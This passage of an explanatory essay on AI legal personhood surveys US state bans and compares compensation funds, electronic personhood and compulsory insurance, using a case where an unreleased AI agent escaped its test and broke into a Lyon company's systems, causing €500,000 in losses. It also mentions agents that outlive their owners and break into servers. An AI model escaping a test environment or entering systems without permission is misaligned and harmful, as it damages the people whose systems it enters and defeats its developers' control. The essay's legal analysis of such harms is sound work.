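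As the list suggests, AI was not the main target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes both laws as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT was released, and the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

AI Frontiers counts four states with bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee, and similar bills in eight more. The count depends on the definition of a ban. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines the term. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025), it clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

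The newer bills focus more on AI itself, and their sponsors often share Nathalie Nevejans's fear that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their machines. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to ban "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Religion is another motive, and Ohio's sponsor relies on the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God.

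State bans on AI personhood, such as those in Idaho and Utah, have little immediate effect, because American law did not treat AI systems as persons before. They mainly stop judges from recognising such a status later. If an AI agent damages a company's servers in Idaho, the company must look for a careless human or a defective product, as it would in a state that has never debated AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that a ban does nothing to improve corporate accountability, and reports that the bills have met almost no organised opposition. Idaho and Utah rejected AI personhood more firmly than the EU did and with much less dispute, yet victims there face the same difficulty.

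The bans could matter more in future. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws or bills it examined has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. If Utah wanted a narrow status for agents that hold a compensation fund, its legislature would first have to change the statute. The EU has no such statute, so it could still adopt a narrow status if one proved useful.

### What a fund or insurance would have changed

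The Lyon company lost €500,000 when an unreleased agent escaped from a test and entered its systems. Even if the Commission had granted the Parliament's whole 2017 legislative request, the company would probably have been no better off, because the request left out electronic persons and concerned robots with bodies.

A fair test of electronic personhood has to assume a history more favourable to it. In this version, EU law made software agents electronic persons, including those still in testing, and each had to pay for the harm it caused even if no one proved carelessness. The agent in this case has a fund of €200,000. Under the alternatives without personhood, the developer must carry €5 million of insurance. The table also assumes that national law compensates both the repairs and the lost sales.

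| Arrangement | What the company must prove | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | The developer's carelessness caused the loss | €500,000 if the developer can pay, otherwise less |
| Electronic person that replaces the developer's liability | The agent caused the loss | €200,000 |
| Electronic person in addition to the developer's fault liability | The agent caused the loss | €200,000, plus €300,000 from the developer if the company also proves carelessness |
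| Compulsory insurance with fault liability | The developer's carelessness caused the loss | €500,000, even if the developer is bankrupt |
| Compulsory insurance with strict liability for the developer | The agent caused the loss | €500,000 |

With an electronic person, the company would have received some money without a dispute over the developer's test records, which helps a victim who cannot prove carelessness. But if the same agent had caused equal losses at three companies, each would have received less than €67,000 from the fund. If the fund replaced the developer's liability, the developer would also have had less reason to isolate its tests properly, which is the moral hazard that opponents feared.

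A bigger fund would help, and insurance is a cheaper way to provide one. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) compares the fund to a minimum capital requirement and considers compulsory insurance more efficient. It also warns that if only the robot is liable, manufacturers and users would not have to pay for any loss above the insured amount. With €5 million of cover, either an electronic person or a strictly liable developer would have paid the Lyon company in full, but the developer would also have been liable for any loss the policy did not cover.

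Compulsory insurance alone would have changed little. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so under fault liability the harmed company would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Insurance would protect the company if the developer went bankrupt, which matters if a start-up ran the test but much less if OpenAI or Google did. *Law-abiding robots* suggests that insurance may also encourage safety work better than a compensation fund. That depends on whether insurers can tell a well-isolated test from a careless one and charge accordingly.

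The company mainly lacks a strict liability rule, which legislators can impose on the developer without creating a new legal person. All five arrangements also assume that the company knows whose agent broke in. A register of agents would help only if the intruder left something behind that matched an entry.

Electronic personhood would add more if no developer remained to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats personhood as still an open question in this case, because an agent may have no accountable principal by design or may outlive the one it had. A fund set aside in advance would still be available to victims, but so would an unexpired insurance policy. The paper instead proposes refusing to register agents without a clear owner and letting the credentials of any agent that lost its owner expire, so that registered services would reject it. An expired credential would not stop an agent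 that breaks into servers. Its victims would need a public scheme like the ones that compensate people hit by uninsured drivers, which do not require the car to have legal personhood.
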